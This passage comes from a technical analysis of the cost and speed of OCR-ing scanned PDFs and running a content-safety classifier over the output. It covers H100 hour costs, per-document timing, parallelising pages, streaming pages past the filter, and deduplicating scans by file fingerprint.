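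The cost is similar for large collections. The roughly 10,000 hours of OCR used for *RefinedGAW* would cost about $27,000, or less than a fifth of a cent per file, at the $2.69 an hour that Poznanski and colleagues assumed for an H100. The OCR model, described in *Unlimited OCR Works* (2026), has a text score of about 96 on OmniDocBench, so OCR at this price need not be unusually poor.

Classifying the text after OCR adds little computing time. A model with 4 billion parameters labelled RefinedGAW's 122 million web pages and PDFs for eighteen properties, including content safety, in about 2,000 H100 hours. That is 0.06 seconds per document, compared with 2.4 seconds per PDF for OCR, so a fairly large text classifier can run on everything OCR produces. The labels were meant for selecting training data and don't measure recall on hazardous scans.

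An operator can shorten the ten-second wait by dividing the pages among several processors. Five H100s would take about two seconds, plus the time to distribute the work. The system can also release each page as soon as the filter has checked it, so the model can start on the first pages while OCR continues. A hazard that only becomes clear across several pages would then be harder to catch.

A search service can also avoid repeating OCR by storing each transcription with a fingerprint of the file, so that only the first user to open a given scan has to wait. The 26 crawls used for RefinedGAW collected 84.9 million copies of PDFs but only 15.0 million distinct files, so removing duplicates first avoided 82 percent of the OCR. A search service would see fewer duplicates, because those crawls visited the same universities repeatedly.
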